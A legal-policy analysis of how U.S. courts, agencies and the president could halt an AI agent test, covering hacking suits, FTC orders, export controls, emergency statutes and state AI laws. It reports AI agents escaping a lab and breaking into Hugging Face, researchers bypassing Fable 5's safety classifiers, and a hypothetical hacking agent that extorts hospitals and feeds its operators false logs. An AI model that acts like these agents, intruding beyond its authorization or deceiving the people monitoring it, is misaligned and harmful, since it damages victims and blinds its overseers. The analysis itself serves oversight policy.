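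California's own hacking law may be easier to use. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under it in San Francisco on September 29. The group also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and it alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

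LASST was not a victim of the break-in, and Hugging Face has not joined the case. LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and says it may do so because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The state's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. LASST seeks no damages, only an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to access computers without authorization. OpenAI could still run the same tests under such an order. The main effect would be that a judge could punish the company for contempt if its agents escaped again.

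### What criminal investigators can halt

A prosecutor cannot order a lab to stop a test, but investigators might stop one while collecting evidence. A judge can approve a search warrant by telephone over a weekend if there is probable cause to believe a crime has occurred. The warrant can cover property used in the crime, which might include the servers running the agents, and seizing them would end the test. However, a warrant does not forbid the lab to restart the test on other machines, and investigators may prefer to copy the data and leave the servers in place. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement, but the Justice Department does not appear to have announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

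Section 1345 of Title 18 lets the Attorney General ask a federal judge to stop someone who is committing or about to commit certain crimes. These are mainly fraud offenses and do not include computer intrusion. For the crimes the section covers, the judge can act at once to prevent continuing and substantial injury to anyone.

The Justice Department has worked around this before. In 2011 it sought an injunction against the operators of Coreflood, a network of infected computers that stole banking credentials, by accusing them of wire fraud and illegal interception. A judge in Connecticut let the government set up a substitute control server and send the infected computers a command to stop running the malware. Perez notes that the June 2026 executive order lists wire fraud alongside hacking among the crimes to prioritize. But wire fraud requires a scheme to cheat somebody. Unlike Coreflood's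 operators, a lab testing its agents normally has no such scheme, so the Attorney General would have an even harder time proving intent than a victim would.

### The two cases in federal court

In the escape case, the victim company has the best claim. Its lawyers can send the lab a letter on Friday night demanding that it remove the agents, then sue under section 1030(g) on Saturday and request a temporary restraining order. Federal courts accept filings at any hour, and a judge can issue the order without hearing from the lab if waiting would cause irreparable injury. The company's logs show the intrusion, and its letter shows that the lab knows about it. Even under the stricter federal test, a judge would probably grant the order by Monday.

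An injunction won by a victim might be too narrow to stop the testing. It should do no more than protect the plaintiff, so the judge might only order the lab to keep its agents out of the plaintiff's servers. If the lab can comply by blocking a few addresses, its agents could still attack others. The victim should therefore ask the judge to end the run, and argue that a lab that has lost control of its agents has no other reliable way to comply.

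The FTC could ask for a broader order under section 13(b), because it acts for the public. Its commissioners would first have to vote to sue, and its lawyers would have to show that a theft of code injures consumers. The agency could perhaps do both in a weekend, but it issued its first formal demands for documents three months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

In the warning case, nobody can sue under section 1030(g), because nobody has suffered a loss. Investigators would have no completed break-in on which to base a search warrant. The FTC could still act, because it can challenge a practice that is only "likely" to injure consumers. Its commissioners argued in the LabMD case that a small chance of a very large injury was enough, a reading that would cover a dangerous test. The appeals court disagreed when it suspended the order in 2016, and read "likely" as excluding a low probability.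 The employee would have to persuade a judge that an escape was probable, while superiors who control the logs disputed it.

If an employee warned in writing that the agents were about to break out, and her superiors let the run continue, a later victim could use the warning as evidence that the lab knew of the danger.

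## Export controls: restricting who may use a model

The Commerce Department can restrict a lab without going to court or showing that anyone has been hurt. It runs export controls, which require companies to get a license before sending certain goods, software and technical knowledge to foreigners. On June 12, 2026, it used these controls for the first time to cut off access to an AI model. Within hours, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models for all users, including Americans. No other federal power has interrupted an AI system so quickly, though in this case it interrupted a product rather than agent testing.

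### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

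At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to obtain a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. He gave no reason for the order, which took effect immediately and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for all users.

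The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The government does not appear to have published its evaluation, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

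The government lifted the restrictions in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, as Reddie (2026) noted. He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and faster notice of serious bypasses. In his June 26 letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick mentioned a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" but did not describe them. Another lab under similar restrictions would therefore not know what it had to do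 to get them lifted.

### How one letter could take effect at once

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main law on exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Normally the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether their product is on it. Fable and Mythos were not on the list. In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a rule adding the weights of the most capable models (the numbers that make up a trained model), but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule.

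Lutnick instead used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement applies from that moment. BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic covered all foreigners, rather than particular buyers as the earlier letters had.

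*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. One is a regulation that allows a license requirement if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that fear a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for using the regulation against users in every country. Used this way, the regulation also restricts people who pose no obvious risk of this kind.

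The other ground is section 4817 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they believe the section requires. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

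An export order could reach people in California because of the deemed-export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. For example, a lab that shows controlled source code to a French engineer in San Francisco has exported it to France under this rule. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign persons.

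### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers mostly agree that giving a foreigner a copy of a model's weights can be an export, because whoever has the weights can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions over the internet to a model on the company's servers and get answers back.

Commerce had long held that this kind of use is not an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS concluded that customers may use software remotely without a license if they receive no technology or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that in 2016 BIS declined to treat potential access to technology alone as a release. The essay also compares models to ordinary programs, which companies distribute in a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read. The deemed-export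 rule does not cover programs in that form, even though an engineer can, with much work, reconstruct some of their source code.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal more about the model than a program's output reveals about its source code. A rival can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that if the possibility of reconstructing source code does not turn a program into an export, the possibility of distillation should not do so for a model. This seems right as a reading of the existing rules, but it is less convincing as policy if distillation is much easier than reconstructing a program, as Anthropic's complaints suggest it may be.

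Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers another theory, that each answer the model gives is an export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an explanation of how to build such an item might qualify, and the user plainly receives it. But this theory supports blocking dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick restricted the models altogether. He would need to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, so the argument again depends on the disputed bypass.

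Congress has considered settling the question with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025. The bill was still pending at the end of June, and the Senate does not appear to have passed it since.

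Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Congress thinks Commerce lacks this power today. The bill is reasonable evidence of that but not proof, since legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already has, and judges are wary of drawing conclusions from bills that never became law.

In November BIS restricted one form of remote access without waiting for the Senate. Its new rule requires a license for advanced chips going into data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS could do this because shipping a chip abroad is certainly an export, and BIS can set conditions on how the buyer uses the chip. The rule does not settle whether talking to a model is an export.

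### What a court could review

Congress exempted export controls from the kind of review that a court used to block the first drilling moratorium in 2010 (50 U.S.C. § 4821). A lab therefore cannot get an export letter overturned just because Commerce explained it poorly or not at all.

A lab could still argue that Commerce exceeded the powers Congress gave it, but it would win only if the error were glaring. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a textile company in Xinjiang asked the federal appeals court in Washington to suspend export restrictions on it. The court refused because the company had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and mandatory prohibition in the law, and it had not. Even if Commerce strained the meaning of the word "release", its reading might well pass that test.

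Constitutional claims are more promising. In August, Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic on constitutional grounds. She wrote that an empty invocation of national security is no "blank check" to retaliate, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She called the government's record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A lab might win if it could show that similar hostility motivated an export letter. But if the lab's agents had just broken into another company, Commerce could point to the break-in as an obvious, legitimate reason for the letter's timing.

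No court ruled on the June letter. Legion, a litigation-technology company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23. It argued that the order exceeded the 2018 Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once access returned. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of suing. Other companies will probably do the same, because willfully violating the Act can bring up to 20 years in prison and a deal may come sooner than a judgment.

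### The defense of the order and the objections

The best argument for the order is that it was faster than a general rule, which takes months to write. Fable had reached a huge public within days. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable is the same model behind filters. A hole in the filters could therefore matter even if the flaws that Amazon's researchers found with it were trivial. Officials were also already worried about who was using Mythos abroad. A press report reposted by Representative Liccardo's office mentions their concern about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access.

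A better filter followed the order in under three weeks. The order's defenders can count that as a success, but it is weak evidence, because Anthropic might have fixed the problem as quickly if officials had shown it the Amazon report and left the models running. Sacks would reply that officials had asked first and Anthropic had refused.

Many critics shared Londoño's complaint that nobody knew the standard. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no lab could release anything, since no lab's safeguards resist every bypass. The House members asked Lutnick what would end the restriction and who would decide. In an August letter, five Democratic senators asked what notice affected companies would get, and whether they could submit technical evidence and appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

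Officials gave Anthropic no written reasons for the order, even in private, and did not publish the criteria for lifting it even after the bypass was closed. A defender could fairly say that, on the first weekend, officials could not publish a standard for a danger they had not foreseen, and that describing the bypass in public might have helped attackers. Neither point explains the lack of private reasons or the later failure to publish the criteria. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX within hours of receiving new evidence and still published its reason.

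The charge that the government used the controls selectively is harder to answer. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, *The Wall Street Journal* traced the letter to concerns that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Kessler would not confirm that. He told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that such evaluations were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

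If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique was no reason to treat Fable differently from its competitors, though an agency may reasonably start with the model it has evidence about. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide restriction. Commerce does not appear to have sent OpenAI a letter after the July break-in, which did more damage than anything Anthropic's users are known to have done with the Amazon technique. These letters are private, however, so outsiders might not know if it had.

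The order also hurt people who defend computer systems. In an open letter reported in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, security experts called the order a unilateral disarmament of Western defenders, because Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind. Lutnick's June 26 exemptions partly met this objection, but mainly for American organizations. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

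### Whether a letter could stop an internal test

Lutnick's order restricted who could have the models, but Anthropic's American employees still could, so the company could keep running them. During the freeze, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and measured how well it worked, which it could hardly have done without using the model.

**A lab with foreign staff.** Commerce could send a letter immediately barring foreign researchers who work directly with the weights from a test, because they have clearly received the technology. For foreign staff who only prompt the model or read its logs, the lab could object, as it could for customers, that using a model is not receiving it. If the test could not run without the barred researchers, the lab would have to pause it until it replaced them or obtained a license.

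A control on weights could make an emergency worse. Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. If a letter arrived on a Friday evening, an on-call engineer from India might not know whether she was still allowed to open the system and shut the agents down. Commerce could exempt foreign employees from the start, as Lutnick eventually did for Anthropic, but then the letter would do nothing to stop the test.

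If a lab keeps the model on computers in the United States and assigns only US citizens to work with it, nothing leaves the country and no foreigner receives anything. Lutnick's letter did cover "transfer (in-country)", but in the 2018 Act that phrase means a change of user or use within a foreign country, so it does not cover a test in San Francisco. Congress has also let Commerce restrict what Americans do, but only in connection with things like weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence services.

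A lab could quickly arrange an all-American team. Few OpenAI employees used July's research prototype, so limiting it to Americans would probably have meant changing a few people's access. The Remote Access Security Act would not close this gap, since it concerns access by foreign persons. It would matter if, for example, the lab's London office were running the test on servers in Texas.

**Agents that reach servers abroad.** If agents running in California break into a server in Germany, the model has not moved, but the agents have sent commands and code out of the country. An electronic transmission is an export if its contents are controlled. Since 2022 the export regulations have covered certain hacking tools and the know-how for developing them, with broad exceptions for friendly countries, and some of what an agent sends might be controlled under these rules. Civil penalties for export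 violations do not require intent, so the lab could not avoid them by arguing that it never told its agents to reach foreign servers. That argument would be much more useful against a hacking claim.

Export controls are, however, poorly suited to policing break-ins. Stolen passwords and ordinary commands are not controlled technology, and code that agents steal goes to the lab, so the lab isn't exporting it. The clearest violation would be an agent copying its own weights to a foreign server after Commerce had required a license to export them. Commerce could also try to require a license for anything the model sends abroad. A lab that could not contain its agents might then have to end the run to comply. But a lab that could block foreign addresses would be free to continue, even if its agents were attacking a U.S. company.

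In the escape case, Commerce could act by Monday. It sent its June letter on a Friday evening, and needed no judge and little evidence to do so. But a lab that had already refused its victim's request could take its foreign staff off the test, keep its agents away from foreign servers and lawfully continue the test.

The letter would be much more effective as leverage. Lutnick could threaten to require licenses for the lab's commercial models. In June, that requirement was enough to shut two of them down for everybody. Few developers would keep a test running if they risked losing their commercial models. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the government's voluntary review of new models. He was talking about releases, but the same threat would work against a test. Carrying it out would also hurt customers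 who had nothing to do with the test, and Commerce would have to justify it by the risk of foreign military use, even if its real concern was something else.

Export controls don't require that anyone has been harmed, which helps in the warning case. But an employee who reports agents probing their environment has not described an export risk. Her report would give Commerce stronger grounds to act if she had seen the agents open a connection through which foreign hackers could copy the model. Commerce could then order the lab to keep the weights from foreigners, but the lab could comply by closing the connection and continuing the test.

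## Emergency powers over property, production, communications and electricity

An export order can keep a model from foreigners, but a lab can still lawfully test it with American staff on American computers. To stop a test inside the country, the president would need another power. Congress has given presidents more than a hundred emergency powers, and four statutes might conceivably apply to an AI developer, covering foreign-owned property, defense production, communications and electricity.

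### What a declaration changes

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can declare an emergency at any time by signing a proclamation. The Act does not define an emergency, and courts have rarely questioned a president's judgment that one exists. A declaration lets the president use emergency powers in other statutes, which he has to name, but does not by itself require companies to do anything. Each statute sets its own conditions and specifies what he may order. An emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but he can veto the resolution.

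A lab's lawyers would therefore gain little by disputing whether an escape is an emergency. They would ask which statute lets the president stop a test. (Defense production and electricity orders do not require a declared national emergency, though they have other conditions.)

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

When declaring an emergency, presidents usually rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* cites a count in which IEEPA was the only or main statute in 65 of 71 declared emergencies. The act lets the president "prevent or prohibit" the use of property, or dealings in it, if a foreign country or foreign citizen has "any interest" in that property. The president must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security,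 foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from abroad.

The foreign interest might not be hard to find, since a lab may rent computers from a foreign-owned company, or its agents may have stolen a foreigner's files. Foreign investors in the lab are a weaker basis, because shareholders do not normally own a company's equipment. A foreign threat would be harder to show. If a San Francisco lab's agents break into American servers, the danger comes from within the United States.

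An emergency that President Obama declared in April 2015 covers malicious cyber activity only if it originates abroad or is directed from there. It would apply if foreign hackers had taken control of the agents or stolen the model. President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, so that officials would learn of foreigners training advanced models on rented computers.

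IEEPA also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In September 2020 a federal judge blocked President Trump's ban on new TikTok downloads partly because of these exemptions. It is unclear whether the exemptions cover a model's weights.

In 2025 Trump stretched the Act further by using it to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act did not authorize the tariffs. The government had relied on the power to "regulate" imports, and the majority held that a power to regulate does not include a power to tax.

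The ruling does not directly affect an order to stop a test, because IEEPA never mentions tariffs but does include the word "prohibit". The majority's reasoning is still unhelpful to a president who wants to use the Act domestically. It described the listed powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or control domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce, and an internal test is not commerce. Three of the six justices in the majority also applied the major questions doctrine, under which a president needs clear authorization from Congress for an unusually consequential power, and they saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough to decide the case, so that part of the opinion is not binding. It still suggests that at least three justices would be skeptical of a claim that IEEPA, a 1977 sanctions law, lets the president supervise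 AI research.

### Whether a power to allocate is a power to forbid

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and does not require a foreign threat. Title I lets the president make companies put government contracts ahead of other work, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Congress has repeatedly widened the definition of national defense, and official guidance on Title I includes responding to cyberattacks. An attack by a lab's agents on a hospital network could plausibly qualify.

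Presidents have mostly used the Act to increase supplies. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used Title I to speed up production of masks and ventilators. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes recent spending under another part of the Act on a gas pipeline and power lines, as well as plans to expand a Texas oil refinery. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

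Allocating can reasonably be read to include forbidding. Commerce Department regulations provide for directives that require a company to stop producing something or prohibit it from using certain facilities. There is also a wartime precedent from 1942, when the War Production Board, acting under an earlier law with similar wording, ordered most American gold mines to close. The mine owners later sought compensation, which the Supreme Court refused in 1958.

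The gold mines also show the limit of the argument. The Board closed them to free scarce miners and machinery for producing copper and other metals that the war effort needed, not because anyone thought gold mining was dangerous to the public. A government that halts an agent test does not want the lab's computers for anything else. It could claim that it did, since advanced chips are scarce, but a judge might see this as a pretext. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

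*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests two less direct methods. The government could reserve chips for labs that meet its safety requirements, or order the other labs to prioritize different work over dangerous models. The paper calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I. It also might not stop a single test. If the government placed a priority order for most of a lab's computing power, the lab could postpone other work and keep the test running on what was left.

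The Act also let the government requisition property until 1953. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let that power expire along with powers over wages, prices, labor disputes and credit.

The rest of the Act could expire soon. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950 but let it lapse in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and later to September 30. The latest extension, in the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, runs to December 11, 2026. Trump signed that law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

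Lawmakers were still negotiating a package of year-end bills on December 3, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quoted a senator who expected another temporary spending law lasting until February or March. Such a law would probably renew the Defense Production Act again, as the last one did. But if agents escaped on the evening of Friday, December 11, officials' power over the lab's facilities might be about to expire.

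A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a longer renewal, to 2031. Its bill would let the president use the priorities power only after a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. If an AI agent escaped, this requirement would be a minor obstacle, because the president could sign the declaration himself.

### The Act and AI developers in 2023 and 2026

The government has already used the Defense Production Act to obtain information about internal AI tests. In October 2023 President Biden directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most capable models to report how they trained the models, how they protected the weights and what they found in red-teaming (attacking their own systems to find flaws). The legal basis was mainly section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the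 Act. Commerce was collecting reports by late January 2024.

Critics objected that the Act is about production, not restriction. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* considers this objection legally dubious, and it seems weak against a demand for information. The memorandum does accept that the reporting duty was unusual. Commerce had mostly used section 705 for one-time surveys of an industry, including one on AI that was last done in 1994, whereas the 2023 reports were to continue indefinitely. No court settled the matter, because Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The program never gave Commerce the power to stop a test that a lab had reported.

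In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that this contradicted the Pentagon's other threat, to declare the company a supply-chain risk, because the Pentagon would be treating Claude as both essential to national security and a danger to it.

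Defense Secretary Hegseth carried out only the supply-chain threat, so no judge had to decide whether the Act could make a developer change its model. The episode is still a reason to be wary of reading Title I broadly. If "allocate" lets a president forbid a test he considers reckless, a later president could use it to order one over the lab's safety objections.

### Closing networks and cutting off electricity

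A government that could not stop a test might try to isolate it. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) contains two powers to close communications equipment.

The first covers radio stations and certain devices that emit electromagnetic radiation. The president may close them, or let a government department take them over, once he has proclaimed a war, a threat of war or a national emergency. Computers emit radiation, so in theory this could reach a data center, but the device must be suitable as a navigational aid beyond five miles. Congress added that requirement in 1951, when it was worried that enemy bombers could home in on American signals. Servers would be of little use for navigation. No president has used this power against computers, though President Roosevelt relied on an earlier version to control and close radio stations in December 1941. *Existing Authorities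 for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* is therefore not quite right in reporting that nobody has ever used it.

The second power fits the internet better because it covers any "facility or station for wire communication", which could include the cables and switching equipment that connect a data center to the outside world. Closing them would cut agents off from other companies' servers. But this power applies only during a state or threat of war involving the United States. An out-of-control test at an American company doesn't meet that condition unless another country is behind it.

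Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order "temporary connections of facilities" and the generation, delivery and transmission of power. He can act without notice or a hearing if he finds an emergency caused by a shortage, a sudden rise in demand or "other causes". "Other causes" seems broad enough to cover a rogue AI, but the section does not mention orders to disconnect a customer.

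Energy Secretaries have used the section to maintain the electricity supply. In 2025 the department ordered a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned retirement. During a winter storm in January 2026, it let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centers, which left more grid power for other customers. That order is the closest any use of the section has come to taking data centers off the grid, and it still allowed their computers to keep running on backup power.

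The government has a stronger power if somebody attacks the grid. Under a 2015 addition to the law, the president can declare a grid security emergency, and the Energy Secretary can then issue orders lasting up to 15 days to protect the electricity system. The Secretary can give these orders to owners, operators and users of critical electric infrastructure. If agents were inside a utility's control system, the government could try to argue that the data center running them was a user. However, the provision covers a "malicious act", and a lab would answer, as it would to a hacking claim, that nobody meant harm.

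### Acting without a statute

If none of these laws fits, the president might claim that the Constitution itself lets him act. President Truman tried this in April 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers were about to strike, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep them running. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

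Truman had alternatives. The Defense Production Act still let the government requisition property, but the government considered the procedure too cumbersome for the crisis. A 1947 labor law would have let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. When Congress wrote that law, it considered letting the government seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

That decision was central to Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which courts still follow. Jackson thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorized his action. If Congress had neither granted nor denied the power, whether the president had it was uncertain and would depend on events. His power was weakest when he defied the will of Congress, because a court could then uphold his action only by finding that Congress had no power to act on the matter. Jackson put Truman in this last category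 because Congress had considered plant seizures and chosen other remedies, even though no statute expressly prohibited the seizure.

A president who halted an AI test on his own authority would argue that Congress has never rejected such a power. This is true in the narrow sense that Congress has never voted it down, as it did plant seizures. The lab would respond that Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953 and let the president close wire networks only during war or the threat of war. It would also cite Congress's failure to pass a 2010 bill that would have let the president order emergency measures on critical computer networks, a power opponents called an internet kill switch. Judges are cautious about failed bills, but the two statutory limits are harder to dismiss. The lab probably has the better argument unless its agents are attacking something like a military system, in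 which case the president could rely on his duty to defend the country.

### Whether a real emergency would make the law irrelevant

These legal limits may seem irrelevant in an emergency, since few officials would wait for a legal memorandum if agents were shutting down hospitals across the country. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study of whether the government could cut the power to an AI system, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. Past presidents have acted before their authority was settled. President Lincoln suspended the right to challenge imprisonment in court in 1861, and Congress approved this only in 1863. The government held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before Truman lost his case. An order to stop a test would need to last only a few days, so even an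 unlawful one could achieve its purpose before a court blocked it.

But most escapes would be less dramatic, and officials would have more reason to hesitate. Colgan and colleagues describe a commercial hacking agent that a mid-sized firm runs in a rented data center. Over several weeks it breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments labeled as consulting fees. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's own monitoring shows nothing wrong. The harm is serious, but at any given moment it looks more like a crime wave than a threat to civilization. An official who acts without clear authority risks a lawsuit and public embarrassment, and so may wait in the hope that somebody else will solve the problem. According to the study, one way a shutdown could go wrong is that people fail to agree in time that an AI is out of control.

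Legal doubt also affects the people who would have to obey, because a data center operator that disconnects a customer may be breaking a contract. Under the Defense Production Act, a company that complies with an order is not liable for damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. This protection is one of the few parts of the Act that never expire. An operator who obeyed a president acting without statutory authority could not count on the same protection.

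The break-in at Hugging Face, which physically hurt nobody, was also of middling severity. A president would have had trouble justifying a declaration of national emergency over it.

### The two cases under emergency law

In the escape case, the president could declare an emergency on Friday evening, before the lab's lawyers had met. He would then have to choose a statute. His best choice would probably be the Defense Production Act, with a directive that prohibits the lab from using its computers for this test. The lab would risk little by disobeying, since the maximum penalty for a willful violation is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But the government could also ask a judge to enforce the directive.

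At that point the emergency power would be much slower to use. The judge would have to decide over a weekend whether "allocate" covers an order that nobody has tried before, and the lab could argue that the government was not allocating anything. The judge would have an easier decision in the victim's own hacking lawsuit. Colgan and colleagues likewise conclude that if companies will not act voluntarily, the courts are the realistic route to a shutdown.

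The answer would change if investigators found on Saturday that foreign hackers were directing the agents. That would meet IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat. If foreigners also had an interest in the servers or the stolen data, the president could prohibit the lab from letting those hackers use its systems. The lab could comply by locking them out, but might have to end the run to do so.

In the warning case, no president is likely to declare an emergency over agents that have not left the lab. The most useful power is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, under which Commerce could subpoena the logs, inspect premises and take sworn testimony without showing that anybody has been hurt. Commerce would have to seek the information in order to administer the Act, for instance to assess whether AI developers that supply the military can contain their own systems. After Biden's order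 in 2023, Commerce took about three months to start collecting reports. A subpoena to one lab could go out much faster, but like a state's subpoena, it would not stop the test.

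## State AI laws: duties to publish and report

Three states have passed laws requiring frontier developers to report some dangers to officials without being asked. Officials have to suspect something before they can subpoena a lab's logs, and these reports may give them a reason to. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on January 1, 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. None of these laws expressly gives an official or a judge the power to halt a test, but the disclosures they require might provide evidence to someone who has that power.

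### Three nearly identical laws

New York and Illinois took most of the wording of their laws from California's. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same thresholds.

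| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
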